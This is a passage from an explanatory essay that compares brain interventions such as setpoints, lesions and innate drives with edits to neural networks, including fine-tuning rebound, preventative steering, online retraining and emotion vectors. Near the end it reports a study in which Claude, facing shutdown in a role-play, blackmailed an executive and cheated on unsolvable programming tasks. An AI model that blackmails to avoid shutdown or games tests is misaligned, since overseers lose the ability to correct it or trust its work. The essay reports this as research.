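where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger, the model loses about 10,000 times as much compression on the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. No part of the network has to measure its distance from the pretrained state and correct it, as a feedback regulator would.

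The theorem concerns an ideal model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data. The theorem also relies on an assumption about how often different texts occur, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that models drift back than that compression causes the drift.

Later evidence gives the idea modest support. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions, using different methods to choose 3,000 of 15,000 examples. Examples that called for the largest changes to the weights left the models closer to their pretrained state and less safe. In one model, attacks meant to get harmful answers succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 18.4% after fine-tuning on these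 examples, and 5.8% after fine-tuning on examples that called for medium-sized changes. Many of the damaging examples had a very short answer where the model would normally have written a long one. So the drift depends a lot on the particular examples, as well as on any general pull.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation. Let a be the probability that a model will give an aligned answer, meaning one that meets its developers' standard. Let A measure how concentrated its aligned answers are on a few possible next words, and M the same for its other answers. Both are sums of squared probabilities. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound is

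−aA + (1 − a)M

and a negative number means a pull away from aligned behavior. Suppose a = 0.9 and M = 0.1. If the aligned answers always begin with the same word, A = 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If they are spread evenly over ten words, A = 0.1 and it is only −0.08. With a = 0.1 and A = 0.1, it becomes +0.08, a pull back toward aligned behavior.

The experiments fit these predictions. Models that had learned safety from narrow, repetitive data lost it faster in later training, even when the later data was unrelated to safety. Models trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data. But Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces in their theory directly, because that is impractical in a large model.

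A pull toward the pretrained state does not explain their most important finding. They trained a behavior into models, trained it out until the models scored about the same as they had at the start, and then trained it in a second time. Models with longer initial training relearned the behavior faster, although all of them began the last stage with similar scores. The earlier training had left a trace that was not visible in their behavior. If the same is true of goals, a model that has apparently lost an unwanted goal through retraining may relearn it with much less training than a model that never had it would need.

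### Editing during training

Retraining can undo an edit because the rest of the network adapts to it. Preventative steering, a method from 2025 research on persona vectors, uses the same adaptation to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Researchers add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterward.

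Researchers can keep a model from learning an unwanted trait by adding that trait to its activations during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that once the activations have moved in that direction, the weights do not need to change to fit the data. As a simplified example, suppose the training data favor a value of 3 along the sycophancy direction, and the model's own value is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to supply the missing 2. If the researcher adds 2 during training, the weights do not need to change, and the value returns to 1 when the steering stops.

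*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared steering during and after training. The researchers taught a model 1,000 facts about events more recent than its original training data. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also made up false information more often. Steering the finished model enough to bring that rate back to normal reduced its accuracy on the new facts to 37%. With steering during training, accuracy was 79%, and the model did about as well as before on a general knowledge test.

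They also tried preventative steering with medical data that did not encourage bad traits. The scores for sycophancy and for making things up, which had been above zero, fell to about zero. The simplified example predicts this drop. If the data favor a value of 1 and the model is already at 1, adding 2 raises the value to 3. Training brings it back to 1 by moving the weights' contribution to −1, and the model stays at −1 when the steering stops. A network in training, like a newborn mouse's brain, can adapt to an intervention, and part of the result may appear only after the intervention ends.

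Preventative steering does not always work this well. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that raised their scores for sycophancy or false information to between 89 and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, the scores were still between 28 and 95%. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain part of the difference. The steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, but barely changed their general knowledge scores.

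Another way to edit during training is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait so that the model does not learn to show it unprompted. Samyani (2026) found in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* that preventative steering usually worked as well or better. For example, it was better at keeping a model trained on a mix of Spanish and French from answering in Spanish. The evidence on preventing broad misbehavior is much weaker. As a commenter pointed out, the test had only eight questions, and in one setting the model misbehaved in just 1.4% of its answers even without either method.

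### Do deployed weights stay frozen?

Some developers retrain a model while people are using it. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, does this with its coding model Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns their reactions into reward signals. It uses these to adjust all the model's weights, then tests the new version for serious regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again. Each round takes about five hours.

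The changes between versions can be useful. In a test on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

But this kind of training can also change what a model pursues in ways nobody intended. Composer was rewarded partly for the edits it made to code and was not penalized for code it did not write, so it learned to ask users clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Asking is often the right thing to do, so the problem is hard to recognize in a single conversation. Across many conversations, however, the share in which Composer edited any code was falling, and it would have fallen steeply if Jackson and colleagues had not noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. If Cursor had edited a goal in Composer by hand, further training could have shifted that goal in a similar way, even without any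 examples that directly opposed the edit.

This is one company's account, so it does not establish how common such rapid updating is in late 2026. Slower retraining is common, and Glass and colleagues describe fine-tuning after deployment as routine for both model providers and their customers. Anyone with enough computing power can also retrain a model whose weights are public, without telling the people who edited it.

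Even Composer does not learn the way an animal does. Each version's weights stay fixed until the next version replaces it, so a conversation cannot change the weights of the model taking part in it. What is learned from that conversation can reach the next version hours later, mixed with what is learned from many other users. The difference between brains and frozen networks therefore holds from the time the weights are edited until the next retraining. During that time the network cannot relearn a goal through its weights, though an agent's notes may still restore one.

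Whether the edit lasts after that depends on which copy the developers train next. If they start from an unedited copy, the edit disappears without any learning. If they continue from the edited version, the edit may survive when the new training does not work against it, as most of the shorter answers did. When training rewards the old behavior, the comparison with a brain that is still learning becomes useful again, and the developers have to test the behavior after each update. Repeating the edit may not be enough, because Glass and colleagues expect that the original direction no longer controls a behavior that has returned by another route, although they have not tested this.

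## Setpoints that counteract an intervention

An animal's body can counteract an intervention without learning. When a drug raises blood pressure, the heart slows and the blood vessels widen, which brings the pressure back down. If a trained network regulated its goals similarly, the effect of an edit could fade even while the weights stayed frozen.

### The parts of a setpoint

A setpoint is the value of a quantity that a feedback process restores after a disturbance. The process needs a measurement of the quantity, a reference value, an error (the difference between the two) and an action that reduces the error. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) lists five parts because it splits the action into a controller, which sets the response, and the organs that carry it out. For body temperature, the sensors are in the skin and the hypothalamus, the reference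 is about 37°C, and the organs include sweat glands and shivering muscles.

The body can hold a variable at a setpoint only if it has a sensor for that variable. Modell and colleagues point out that the body has sensors for blood pressure but none that directly measure heart rate, which it adjusts to keep blood pressure steady. The body should therefore counteract a drug that slows the heart only if the drug also changes something the body senses.

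The setpoint can also change. During a fever it rises, and the body shivers to reach the higher temperature. If an intervention changes the setpoint, the regulator therefore moves the system toward the new value instead of counteracting the intervention.

Many stable things are not regulated in this sense. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, although nothing measures its position. If a steady wind blows on it, it comes to rest off-center and stays there.

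Scientists disagree about which of these descriptions fits body weight. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* (2025) argues for a setpoint. In this account, hormones signal that fat stores are shrinking, and the brain triggers responses that rebuild them. Overfeeding triggers the opposite responses.

The Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior's *Ingestive Classics* describes a 1977 model by Wirtshafter and Davis that needs no reference value. Let s be how strongly the available food stimulates eating, and h how strongly body weight holds eating back. Weight then stops changing at a "settling point":

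weight = s/h

If s = 20 and h = 0.25, weight settles at 80 kg. A drug that lowers s to 15 brings weight down to 60 kg and keeps it there while the person takes it. When they stop, they eat more than they burn until their weight returns to 80 kg. Overeating after a diet therefore does not prove that there is a setpoint.

Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018) write in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* that large population studies do not give consistent evidence that biology controls human weight at all. They also describe a compromise model with an upper and a lower setpoint and a settling point in between.

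### Tolerance and rebound

A small calculation shows what a regulator does to a drug. Let x be the regulated quantity, u the body's own contribution and d the drug's:

x = u + d

The reference is 10, and at each step the body changes u by half the error:

new u = u + ½(10 − x)

Engineers call this an integral controller, because u adds up all the past errors. The last column of the table shows a fixed function, in which u is always 10.

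| Time | d | u | x with the controller | x with u fixed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Drug starts | −4 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 step later | −4 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 steps later | −4 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 steps later | −4 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Many steps later | −4 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Drug stops | 0 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 step later | 0 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

The controller produces tolerance, so the same dose stops working. Once u has reached 14, bringing x down to 6 again takes a dose of −8, twice the original. The controller also produces rebound. When the drug stops, u is still 14, so x overshoots to 14 before it returns to 10. The fixed function produces neither effect, because its output stays at 6 for as long as the drug lasts and then goes straight back to 10.

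Alcohol dampens brain activity, and heavy drinkers gradually need more of it to get the same effect. If they stop suddenly, they can become agitated and have seizures, which looks like the overshoot in the table. This tolerance alone is weaker evidence of a regulator, because a drug can also lose its effect when the liver breaks it down faster.

Feedback can also oppose a drug without storing anything. If u depends only on the present error, as in u = 10 + ½(10 − x), then x settles at about 7.3 when d = −4. This feedback cancels a third of the drug's effect, but x returns to exactly 10 when the drug stops. A system that partly compensates for an intervention therefore rebounds afterward only if it has stored a correction.

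### Setpoints in single neurons

Single neurons also seem to regulate their own activity. Turrigiano and colleagues grew neurons from the visual cortex of rats in a dish and blocked their firing with tetrodotoxin. The neurons became more sensitive to input. *Reconciling Homeostatic and Use-Dependent Plasticity in the Context of Somatosensory Deprivation* reports that their average response to a tiny, spontaneous release of neurotransmitter rose to 192% of normal. A drug that blocks inhibition first raised firing to 265% of normal, but over 48 hours the neurons' responses shrank to 70% of normal.

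Neuroscientists call this synaptic scaling. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* describes it as multiplicative, meaning a neuron changes all its connections by the same factor. Connections of strength 1, 2 and 4 would become 1.92, 3.84 and 7.68, so the second would still be twice as strong as the first. The neuron could then correct its overall activity without erasing the learning stored in the relative strengths of its connections.

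Some computer models write this as a controller. In *Electrostimulation to reduce synaptic scaling driven progression of Alzheimer's disease*, a cell with firing rate a and target rate g multiplies its inputs by a factor c, which changes at the rate

βc(g − a) + γc∫(g − a)dt

where β and γ set the strength of the two terms. The first term responds to the present error. The second grows the longer an error lasts. Since c stops changing only when the errors are gone, it does the job that u does in the table. A 2025 model in *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity* instead measures calcium inside the cell, which builds up as the cell fires.

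Real neurons are more complicated than these equations. *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* (2024) reports that scaling of the main excitatory connections is often not multiplicative and seems to happen at individual synapses, so it may not be what keeps the firing rate steady. Neurons have other ways to keep it steady, and *Rapid homeostatic plasticity and neuropsychiatric therapeutics* (2022) notes that they can change their ion channels, the pores that control how easily a cell fires.

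### Temporary silencing and permanent lesions

Regulation of this kind may explain why silencing a brain region for an hour can do more harm than destroying it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each rat developed its own precise way of moving. When the researchers silenced the motor cortex of five rats with muscimol, the rats' performance collapsed. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed did well when tested 5 to 10 days after surgery, even though the lesions covered a far larger area than the drug reached. In the one rat that underwent both procedures, the lowest dose of the drug disrupted its movements, but ten days after the lesion it pressed the lever as well as before.

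The lesioned rats had not practiced between surgery and the test, so they could not have relearned the skill. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even when the pulse lasted only 50 milliseconds.

Otchy and colleagues found the same contrast in zebra finches, whose song circuit is much better understood. They targeted Nif, a small region that excites HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif destroyed started singing again two days after surgery, and their songs were close to the originals. Five others that received muscimol in Nif usually sang within 20 minutes, but they sounded like young birds just starting to learn. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

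The lesioned birds had been silent for the first day, so nobody knew how the lesion would have affected their song during that time. The researchers therefore recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on the same side of the brain with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. The birds sang again after a little over an hour, and some of these early songs were badly degraded. Their song was back to normal by the second day. By the third, the remaining difference in HVC's activity during song was no larger than the usual drift in such recordings.

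They then modeled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each group triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach the firing threshold, and the chain slowed down or stopped early. When neurons that fired too little became easier to trigger, the chain ran to the end again. The birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered. This is consistent with regulation of firing in HVC, but the researchers did not manipulate that regulation and could not exclude other mechanisms.

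Otchy and colleagues call a region "permissive" if a behavior needs its activity but gets no essential information from it. An "instructive" region supplies information or computation that the behavior cannot get elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for a song the bird already knows. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, add that recovery does not prove a region is permissive, because other circuits might take over the work of an instructive region. They describe a similar contrast in hearing research, where rodents could still detect sounds after permanent lesions of the primary auditory cortex, but temporary silencing caused mild to severe problems.

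A network with frozen weights cannot make its later neurons easier to trigger, so even a permanent ablation is more like the muscimol experiment than the lesion, and a part that is only permissive can keep looking essential. Suppose a later neuron responds only when its input exceeds 5. One attention head always supplies 3, and another supplies 4 when the network should act and 0 when it should not. Ablating the first head leaves at most 4, so the network never acts, even though that head had no information about when to act. In this case, the researcher can avoid the mistake by replacing the head's output with its average, 3, instead of zero.

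### Recovery to a different state

In these finches, the song and the activity in HVC recovered together, so either could have been the regulated quantity. *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* (Torok et al., 2025) separated the two by using a virus to deliver part of the tetanus toxin to HVC, to stop its inhibitory neurons from passing on signals. The song degraded within days and was unrecognizable for weeks. After 40 to 70 days the original song began to return, and it eventually came very close to what the bird had sung before. But in recordings made in the dark, neurons in HVC still fired less than in untreated birds, and neurons in the next region downstream fired more.

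A regulator that returned every neuron to its old firing rate would not leave the two regions changed in opposite directions. Torok and colleagues suggest that these opposite changes keep the regions' combined output constant. Three birds recovered even though they had already lost LMAN, a region young birds need to learn a song by trial and error. This is evidence against the alternative explanation, that the bird hears its own bad song and corrects it by trial and error. The Chen Institute's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* describes an earlier study from the same laboratory, in which finches regained their song without practice after the researchers disrupted other HVC neurons.

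The reviewers had two serious doubts about the 2025 study. The researchers had not directly confirmed that the virus silenced inhibitory neurons, and for the birds without LMAN they showed only example song recordings, with no measurements. But the song did come back even though brain activity did not fully return to normal, so the behavior must not have depended on restoring the original firing pattern. Nobody yet knows what the brain measures to restore the song. Similarly, FIAS's *Neighbourly help in the brain* (2025) reports that when neurons in the cerebral cortex die, others take over their tasks.

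Edited language models can show a similar mismatch. After Glass and colleagues deleted a component, retraining brought back refusals but almost none of the deleted component.

### Drives without a setpoint

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that brains do not regulate everything that motivates an animal. He was replying to *The Mind in the Wheel*, a blog series that explains the mind as a collection of thermostat-like loops. In the series, each loop has a reference value and an error signal, emotions are the errors, and happiness comes from correcting them.

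Byrnes accepts that the brain uses feedback but thinks the setpoint model is too simple even for hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach activates AgRP neurons, the hunger cells whose loss can starve an adult mouse, and hormones from a full gut and from fat quiet them. These neurons influence appetite, pain tolerance and how much energy the body uses for heat. This is clearly feedback, but it is hard to find one reference value or one place where the brain subtracts the actual value from it.

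Pleasure fits the theory even less well. Under the theory, someone who enjoys a beautiful view would have to be correcting a shortage of beautiful views, and someone who injects heroin would have to be correcting a shortage of heroin. Byrnes thinks it is simpler to say that pleasure signals that something good is happening, and that correcting an imbalance is one important case. Anger is also hard for the theory to explain, because angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, which makes the supposed error larger. The University of Sussex textbook chapter *Motivated behaviour* likewise says that much of human motivation is not regulatory, and that people eat for reasons other than a lack of nutrition.

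Given this objection, tolerance and rebound are good predictions where a regulator measures what the intervention changes, but not for every drive. Even where a regulator exists, it may be unable to compensate if the intervention destroys part of it, as killing AgRP neurons does in adult mice.

### Looking for setpoints in networks

Normalization layers are the obvious place to look in a frozen network. Most transformers have them, and they rescale the activations before the next component reads them. In a common version, the layer divides each number in the list h by

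√(average of the squared entries of h)

so that the result always has the same overall size. (The layer usually also multiplies each entry by a fixed number from training, which the example leaves out.) If h = (3, 4), the divisor is about 3.54 and the result is (0.85, 1.13). Doubling h to (6, 8) gives the same result, so normalization completely cancels an intervention that only makes the activations larger.

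Steering usually changes their direction as well. Adding 2 to the first entry gives (5, 4), which the layer normalizes to (1.10, 0.88). The first entry grows by about 30%, compared with 67% before normalization. The layer weakens the steering but does not restore the original values. When the steering stops, the result is (0.85, 1.13) again, with no overshoot.

Normalization measures the size of the activations and, loosely speaking, has a reference, which is the fixed size of its output. It does not compute an error or correct what it measured, so the residual stream still contains (5, 4). It also stores nothing. Normalization contributes to self-repair, in which later parts of a network partly offset an ablation, but it holds the size of the activations constant, and that size is not a goal.

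Resistance to retraining lacks other parts of a setpoint system. Elasticity, the pull back toward pretrained behavior, has no measurement or reference value, so there is no error to correct. It looks more like the settling point in the 1977 model of body weight, where opposing influences balance, and it has no effect while the weights are frozen.

Training itself has all four parts. The training program measures the network's output, compares it with a target and changes the weights to reduce the error. These changes add up over many steps, as u does in the table. Training can also cause a rebound, like the drop in sycophancy after Chen and Arditi's preventative steering stopped.

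But this regulator is outside the network, and it stops working when training stops. Developers also choose its reference. Some training methods add a penalty for moving away from a saved copy of the model, which is very close to an explicit setpoint. The penalty works against an edit if the copy was saved before the edit, and helps to preserve it if the copy is of the edited model.

The closest thing to a regulator in a frozen model works through the text the model writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Another model rated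 the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of its steered responses and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 trials without steering included a restart.

To find out what triggered the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues pasted the off-topic openings into an unsteered model. It started over in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model, and its restarts were more likely to succeed. The model can therefore detect the problem from the text alone.

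Reading that text does not fully explain why the model then stays on topic. Under continued steering, text that followed a natural correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers instead supplied an on-topic passage of the same length, the continuation scored 30.4, and with no passage it scored 8.7. The wording of the correction may be especially helpful, or other processes inside the network may contribute. Ablating 26 features linked to self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter.

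All four parts are present here, at least loosely. The model reads what it has written, the user's question serves as the reference, a mismatch between them is the error, and starting over is the correction. The context stores the result. But the model usually doesn't start over, and there is no sign that the loop builds up a correction matched to the strength of the steering, as an integral controller would. The loop also depends on instructions, since telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

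AI agents can have a stronger loop because they also get feedback from their tools. A coding agent that runs tests and revises its program until they pass has a measured quantity, a reference and a way to correct errors, even though its weights are frozen. If steering makes its first drafts worse, the finished program may be no different. The loop corrects only what the tests measure, so steering could still change the agent's style or its choice of supplier.

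Whether an agent counteracts an edit to its goal probably depends a lot on whether the edit also changes the reference it checks itself against. An agent edited to ignore part of its written instructions might notice the mismatch when it rereads them. If the edit changes how it understands those instructions, rereading them could reinforce the new goal. McKenzie and colleagues steered models only toward irrelevant topics, and they leave open whether models resist steering toward harmful or dishonest behavior in the same way.

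## How drives are organized in brains and networks

Hunger comes from circuits that form in an animal's brain before the animal has learned anything about food. A language model starts as random numbers, and any goals it has come from training. Byrnes's theory of the brain helps explain why this difference might matter for interventions.

### A learning part and an innate part

Byrnes sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their output is useless at first and becomes useful only with experience. More than 90% of the human brain's volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the rest. Byrnes calls these the Steering Subsystem, but "the innate part" is less likely to be confused with steering a network's activations.

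The innate part of the brain controls reflexes and supplies drives and rewards. Adam Marblestone, who explains the theory in Asterisk, points out that the learning parts of squirrel and human brains have much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because their innate parts reward different things.

The innate part also needs its own sensory processing. Mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is usually a bird. The genome cannot wire this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortical neurons that will come to represent such shapes are not fixed in advance. The superior colliculus, a separate and mostly innate visual region, can detect them from the start.

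It is harder to explain how innate drives respond to learned concepts. Someone may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but the innate part of the brain has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains learned circuits, called Thought Assessors, that predict what the innate part is about to do. A baby laughs at tickling because innate circuits respond to mild danger in a safe setting. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter, and years later it can trigger the same response to a joke.

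If evolution built many separate drives into the innate part, that part should contain many kinds of cells. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that it does. Recent atlases of the mouse brain found the greatest variety of cell types in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions, while the cortex, striatum and hippocampus mostly repeat the same types. Many neuroscientists had expected the greatest variety in the cortex, and one estimated that it might have 1,000 cell types. Chen and Macosko compare the innate part to tax software, which needs a separate piece of code for each special rule.

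Chen and Macosko's interpretation of the cell counts depends on Byrnes's theory, though the counts themselves do not. They credit him with the idea and thank him for help with the writing, so their paper is not independent support. Many of the cell types might also have nothing to do with reward and instead serve the reflexes these regions control. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order to keep food out of the airway.

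Stimulation experiments are better evidence that drives originate there. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. In people, stimulation of the midbrain and hypothalamus has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity.

Marblestone likes the theory but says its details are far from validated, and that testing them would take large brain-mapping projects. Some people with a background in neuroscience also think it makes the cortex too uniform. Genes lay down the cortex's long-range wiring before birth, which is why everyone's visual cortex is at the back of the head. Dopamine, which the theory treats largely as a reward signal, also seems to carry information about features of a reward unrelated to its value. These are reasons to doubt the theory's account of how the brain learns, but not to doubt that the hypothalamus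 and brainstem generate drives throughout life.

### Where reward comes from

Byrnes's division suggests an argument against using brain interventions to predict network edits:

1. A brain carries its source of reward with it throughout life.
2. A program outside a network computes its reward during training, and usually nothing computes it when the network is in use.
3. So an intervention on a brain can change the source of reward, while an edit to a trained network can change only what training left behind.

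While the maze network was being trained, a program recorded a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached the cheese. Deleting the line of code that recorded this reward after training would not change how the mouse moved. By contrast, killing the AgRP neurons of a real adult mouse almost immediately changes how much it eats.

An animal also keeps learning after an intervention changes what it finds rewarding. If an intervention makes sweet food unpleasant to a rat, the rat will learn to avoid the places where it finds sweet food, and perhaps the sounds that announce it. If a researcher makes a frozen network avoid sweet food, the network learns nothing further from the change. If an experimenter disrupts a rat's habit of visiting a feeder but leaves its hunger intact, hunger can lead the rat to relearn the habit.

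Brains carry a source of reward, but it changes over time and is only partly innate. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance all change the relative strength of drives. Songbirds go further, because they learn part of what they find rewarding. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to whether each note it sings comes closer to that memory. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. Changing the memory should therefore change what the bird finds rewarding, even if the innate part stays the same.

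GLP-1 medications act on hundreds of cell populations in the brain's innate part, and also on learning regions involved in craving and responses to cues. If one of these drugs makes a patient want alcohol less, we can't tell from that alone whether it changed the source of reward or something the patient had learned.

The claim that networks in use have no reward is roughly right for chatbots. Developers typically train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores as rewards when training the chatbot. That separate model is not running when users talk to the chatbot. Companies that keep updating a chatbot after release reintroduce rewards, but these still come from outside the network.

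Reward can also arrive in the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) studied how the language model Llama learns by trial and error while its weights stay frozen. The central quantity is the temporal difference error, which measures how much better or worse things have just become than expected:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward expected from a given state, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ = 1 and a player expects 0.4 points. One move brings no points but raises the expectation to 0.9. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the move went better than expected. Some dopamine neurons respond in a similar way. The researchers compared Llama's activations with the errors computed by standard reinforcement learning programs and found internal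 features that tracked those errors.

A frozen network can respond to reward and even compute something like a dopamine signal, but a person or program still has to write the rewards into the prompt. An edit could change how the network reacts to those rewards without changing where they come from.

Today's language models aren't built this way, but Byrnes expects AI developers to end up with designs that, like the brain, have a built-in source of reward and keep learning. An edit to such a system could change that source directly.

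The argument is mostly sound for current networks, but developers can also change the source of reward by rewriting the program that computes it and then retraining the network. This is closer to altering an animal's hypothalamus than any edit to a finished network is. Editing a frozen network is more like changing an adult's learned habits while preventing all further learning.

### Following the cheese

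Training can still leave a network with a goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues searched Turner's maze network for the parts that represent the cheese (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). The network has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 in which the position of the active spot tracked the position of the cheese.

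To test these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' values with ones recorded in a different maze. They then checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner divide. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, along with a little other information.

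Next, the researchers set a single activation in one channel to +5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work everywhere and worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner.

They measured success by the typical probability, per step, of taking the direct route to the target. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step route with exactly these probabilities, editing all 11 channels instead of one would double the mouse's chance of going straight to the target, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of following cheese that the researchers did not find.

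The network's two goals also seem partly separate. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding a similar vector for the top-right corner produced both effects at once, which surprised the researchers. But the corner vector, like the cheese vector, worked in only one direction. Subtracting it did not keep the mouse away from the corner.

Which goal the mouse pursues depends on the maze. Mini and colleagues used three distances, such as the distance from the dividing square to the cheese, to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 71.4% accurate. The straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the mouse is drawn more strongly to cheese that looks close. The sight of nearby food can tempt an animal in a similar way. But an animal eventually gets full, and this network doesn't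 track how much cheese the mouse has found.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Emotions are closer to drives than a preference for cheese is, because they can affect many kinds of behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

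They then tested whether these vectors affect preferences. They asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read the names of certain activities raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one.

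These are answers to questions about preferences, and a model might choose differently when it has work to do. The vector also acted only on the words for particular activities, making those activities more or less attractive rather than putting the model in a good or bad mood.

In one behavioral experiment, the model played an email assistant that learned someone was about to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* reports that the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases without steering and 72% with steering toward desperation. Steering toward calm reduced the rate to zero. Steering toward moderate anger also increased blackmail, but strong anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

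The "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. The news site The Decoder reports that the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical while it cheated. The vector can therefore change what the model does without making its writing sound desperate.

However, Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persists in the model's activations. The emotion vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. They can represent the user's feelings while the model reads a message and the assistant's feelings just before it answers. In one test, a user wrote about feeling great after taking Tylenol. The "terrified" vector became more active when the dose was dangerously high, although the user expressed no fear.

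The model can still track an emotion by attending to earlier text. If a user says that a marriage has been going badly and then describes an anniversary party, the later layers respond to the party differently than they do after good news. But the emotional background is lost if the earlier text is removed, whereas a mouse that has not eaten for a day stays hungry even if it remembers nothing about that day.

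*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the vectors in Claude do only part of what emotions do in animals, because they change the model's output without reorganizing its attention, decision speed and motivational state. Decision speed is a questionable test, since a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word. The point about motivation is stronger, because a frightened animal stops looking for food and starts looking for a way out, and may keep looking after the threat has gone. The paper also notes that human emotions have variable patterns of brain activity, while the vectors are consistent.

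The vectors also have a different origin. A model needs to represent emotions to predict text by and about people, and Sofroniew and colleagues think it later draws on this knowledge to play an assistant. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus and the "desperate" vector may both produce something that looks like despair, but the electrode acts on a largely innate region, while the vector acts on a concept the model learned from text.

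### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons

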